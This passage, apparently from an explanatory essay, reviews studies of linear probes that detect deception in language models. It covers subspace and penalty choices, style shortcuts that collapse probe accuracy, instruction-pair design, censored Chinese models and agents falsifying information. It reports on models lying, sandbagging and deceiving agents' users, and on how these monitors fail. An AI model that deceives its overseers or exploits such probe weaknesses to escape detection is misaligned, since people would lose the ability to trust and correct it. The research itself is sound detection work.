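Restricting the weights to a subspace corresponds to a Gaussian prior with its usual variance along the chosen components and zero variance along the others. Like the caps on Drebin's weights, it excludes some classifiers regardless of the data. A 19-component probe also has far less freedom to overfit, since it could almost never match random labels on 231 examples. But the gain depended more on which components were kept than on how few there were. Yoo and Skapars also trained a probe on the 19 components with the highest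 variance, and it did far worse than the judged set on both of the harder collections.

The judge's descriptions of the components suggest why. The role-play probe put its largest weight on a component that mostly separates denials from admissions and relies on surface cues such as an explicit "No". A component that helped on both harder collections separates denying or deflecting from giving details, and an insider-trading report can deflect without containing the word "no".

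The ℓ2 penalty may also push the probe towards the wrong components, because it favours large signals, as it did with ProGAN's trace. Of the 15 components that the role-play probe relied on most, 11 were among the 20 with the highest variance. But 8 of the 13 components that the label-guided search chose for insider-trading reports ranked below fiftieth by variance, so the useful signals there seem to have been among the smaller ones.

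Yoo and Skapars used λ = 10 throughout, so they did not test how much a different strength would have helped. They used one model, one layer and one training collection, and only 61 of the insider-trading reports are deceptive. The gain on sandbagging is so small that the experiment needs repeating. Yoo and Skapars also did not change the model's internal components to check whether these play the role the judge described.

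### Shortcuts that no penalty strength removes

Choosing components by their meaning adds information that the training labels lack. More varied training data can also add it, sometimes more reliably. Suppose one feature records the style that an instruction to lie produces, and a weaker one records deception itself. In the training data, every deceptive answer is at (2, 1) and every honest one is at (−2, −1). The weights are then in the ratio 2 to 1 for every penalty strength λ, so a deceptive answer in a new style, at (−2, 1), always scores below zero.

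If the designer adds deceptive examples at (−2, 1) and honest ones at (2, −1), style no longer predicts the label, and the first weight is exactly 0, again for every λ. Excluding the first feature in advance would have the same effect, but the designer would already have to know that it was the shortcut.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested for this kind of failure in four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 models. Kumar trained each probe on 1,200 answers to factual questions, half of them written under an instruction to lie. The smallest model has 1,152 activations per token and the largest has 5,376. AUROC on new questions was at least 0.998 for every model. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a small child and a sarcastic speaker. The average AUROC fell to between 0.485 and 0.759, and was lowest for the largest model.

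Kumar chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation from four values spanning a factor of 1,000. This tuning could not detect a problem with the penalty because every fold contained the same plain style of answer, which hid the shortcut, as happened with the Android detector that recognised app stores.

Adding answers in four of the styles to the training data improved the probe's performance on the other four, which it had never seen. Its average AUROC on those rose from 0.916 to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.921 to 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar presents this as a recovery from the collapse to 0.485, but much of it came from reading a different layer. At the layer used for the second experiment, the probe trained without extra styles already scored 0.921, though the extra data still removed most of the remaining error.

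Even the improved probes may detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive training answers were correct despite the instruction to lie. Kumar's original probes ranked these about as high as the successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. Such probes might help an operator who wants to know when a model is working under deceptive instructions, but they are less useful for checking whether a particular statement is false.

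Kumar also argues that no single direction represents deception, partly because a probe on the first principal component alone had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. That result doesn't support the claim, because every linear probe scores answers along a single direction, including the ones with an AUROC above 0.998. It shows only that the direction of greatest variance is a poor choice, which agrees with Yoo and Skapars. Better evidence for the claim comes from testing probes on a type of deception they weren't trained on. On the largest model, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

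### Choosing what the probe should contrast

Training data can also differ in the distinction the probe has to learn. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the choice of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

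Changing the pair of instructions could therefore affect these probes a lot, while adding facts of a different kind would have had little effect. However, the shares of variance depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they wrote dozens of instruction pairs. They found that a penalty of λ = 1 worked best but don't report the penalty's share of variance, so we can't directly compare its effect with that of the instructions.

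Across ten collections of deceptive answers, the standard instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate data, raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each collection, from a set of pairs that each described one type of deception, gave 0.797. The largest gain was on MASK, a benchmark in which models face pressure to contradict what they know. On one part of MASK, the standard pair scored 0.374, worse than chance, and a pair about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

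In one case, the instructions told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, but it answered truthfully about software faults. The standard probe wrongly flagged this answer, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react to a model departing from its assigned role, even when it does so by telling the truth.

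The 0.797 is too optimistic as a forecast because the researchers chose each winning pair using the same answers they scored it on. When they chose the winner on one half of a collection and tested on the other half, the same pair came first 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. They also generated test answers for 16 known types of deception, and the probe written for each type beat the standard one in 12 of the 16.

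Probes trained on a collection's own answers scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. As in Yoo and Skapars's experiment, the activations contained enough information, but the training contrast failed to isolate it. Designers should therefore probably try to obtain examples of the deception they worry about before tuning λ. A penalty or a restricted subspace helps more when such examples are unavailable, or when the training data already vary enough for different values of λ to give different rankings.

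### Lies without an instruction to lie

Almost all these collections use instructions to induce deception. Casademunt and colleagues looked for a more natural case in Chinese models trained to censor certain political topics. These models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have learned the facts.

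Probes trained on ordinary instruction pairs transferred only partly to these answers. On Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 85.7% of the untruthful answers but also 43.0% of the truthful ones. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 68.7% and 3.2%. Balanced accuracy was 71.3% for the first model and 82.7% for the second. Asking each model to classify its own answers gave 86.3% and 83.2%, but took more compute. None of these models had been trained to evade a probe, which would be a harder test than a new dataset.

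*AgentDecept* (2026) found a high AUROC but a poor detection rate when it tested probes on records of AI agents using software tools to carry out tasks. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, whose activations are not public, so the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same records. For falsified information, the AUROC was 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive records when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%.

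Those false positive rates are per turn, and an agent may take many turns over a task. If errors on different turns were independent, a probe that flags 1% of neutral turns would flag about 18% of harmless 20-turn records, which is nearly the share of deceptive records it catches.
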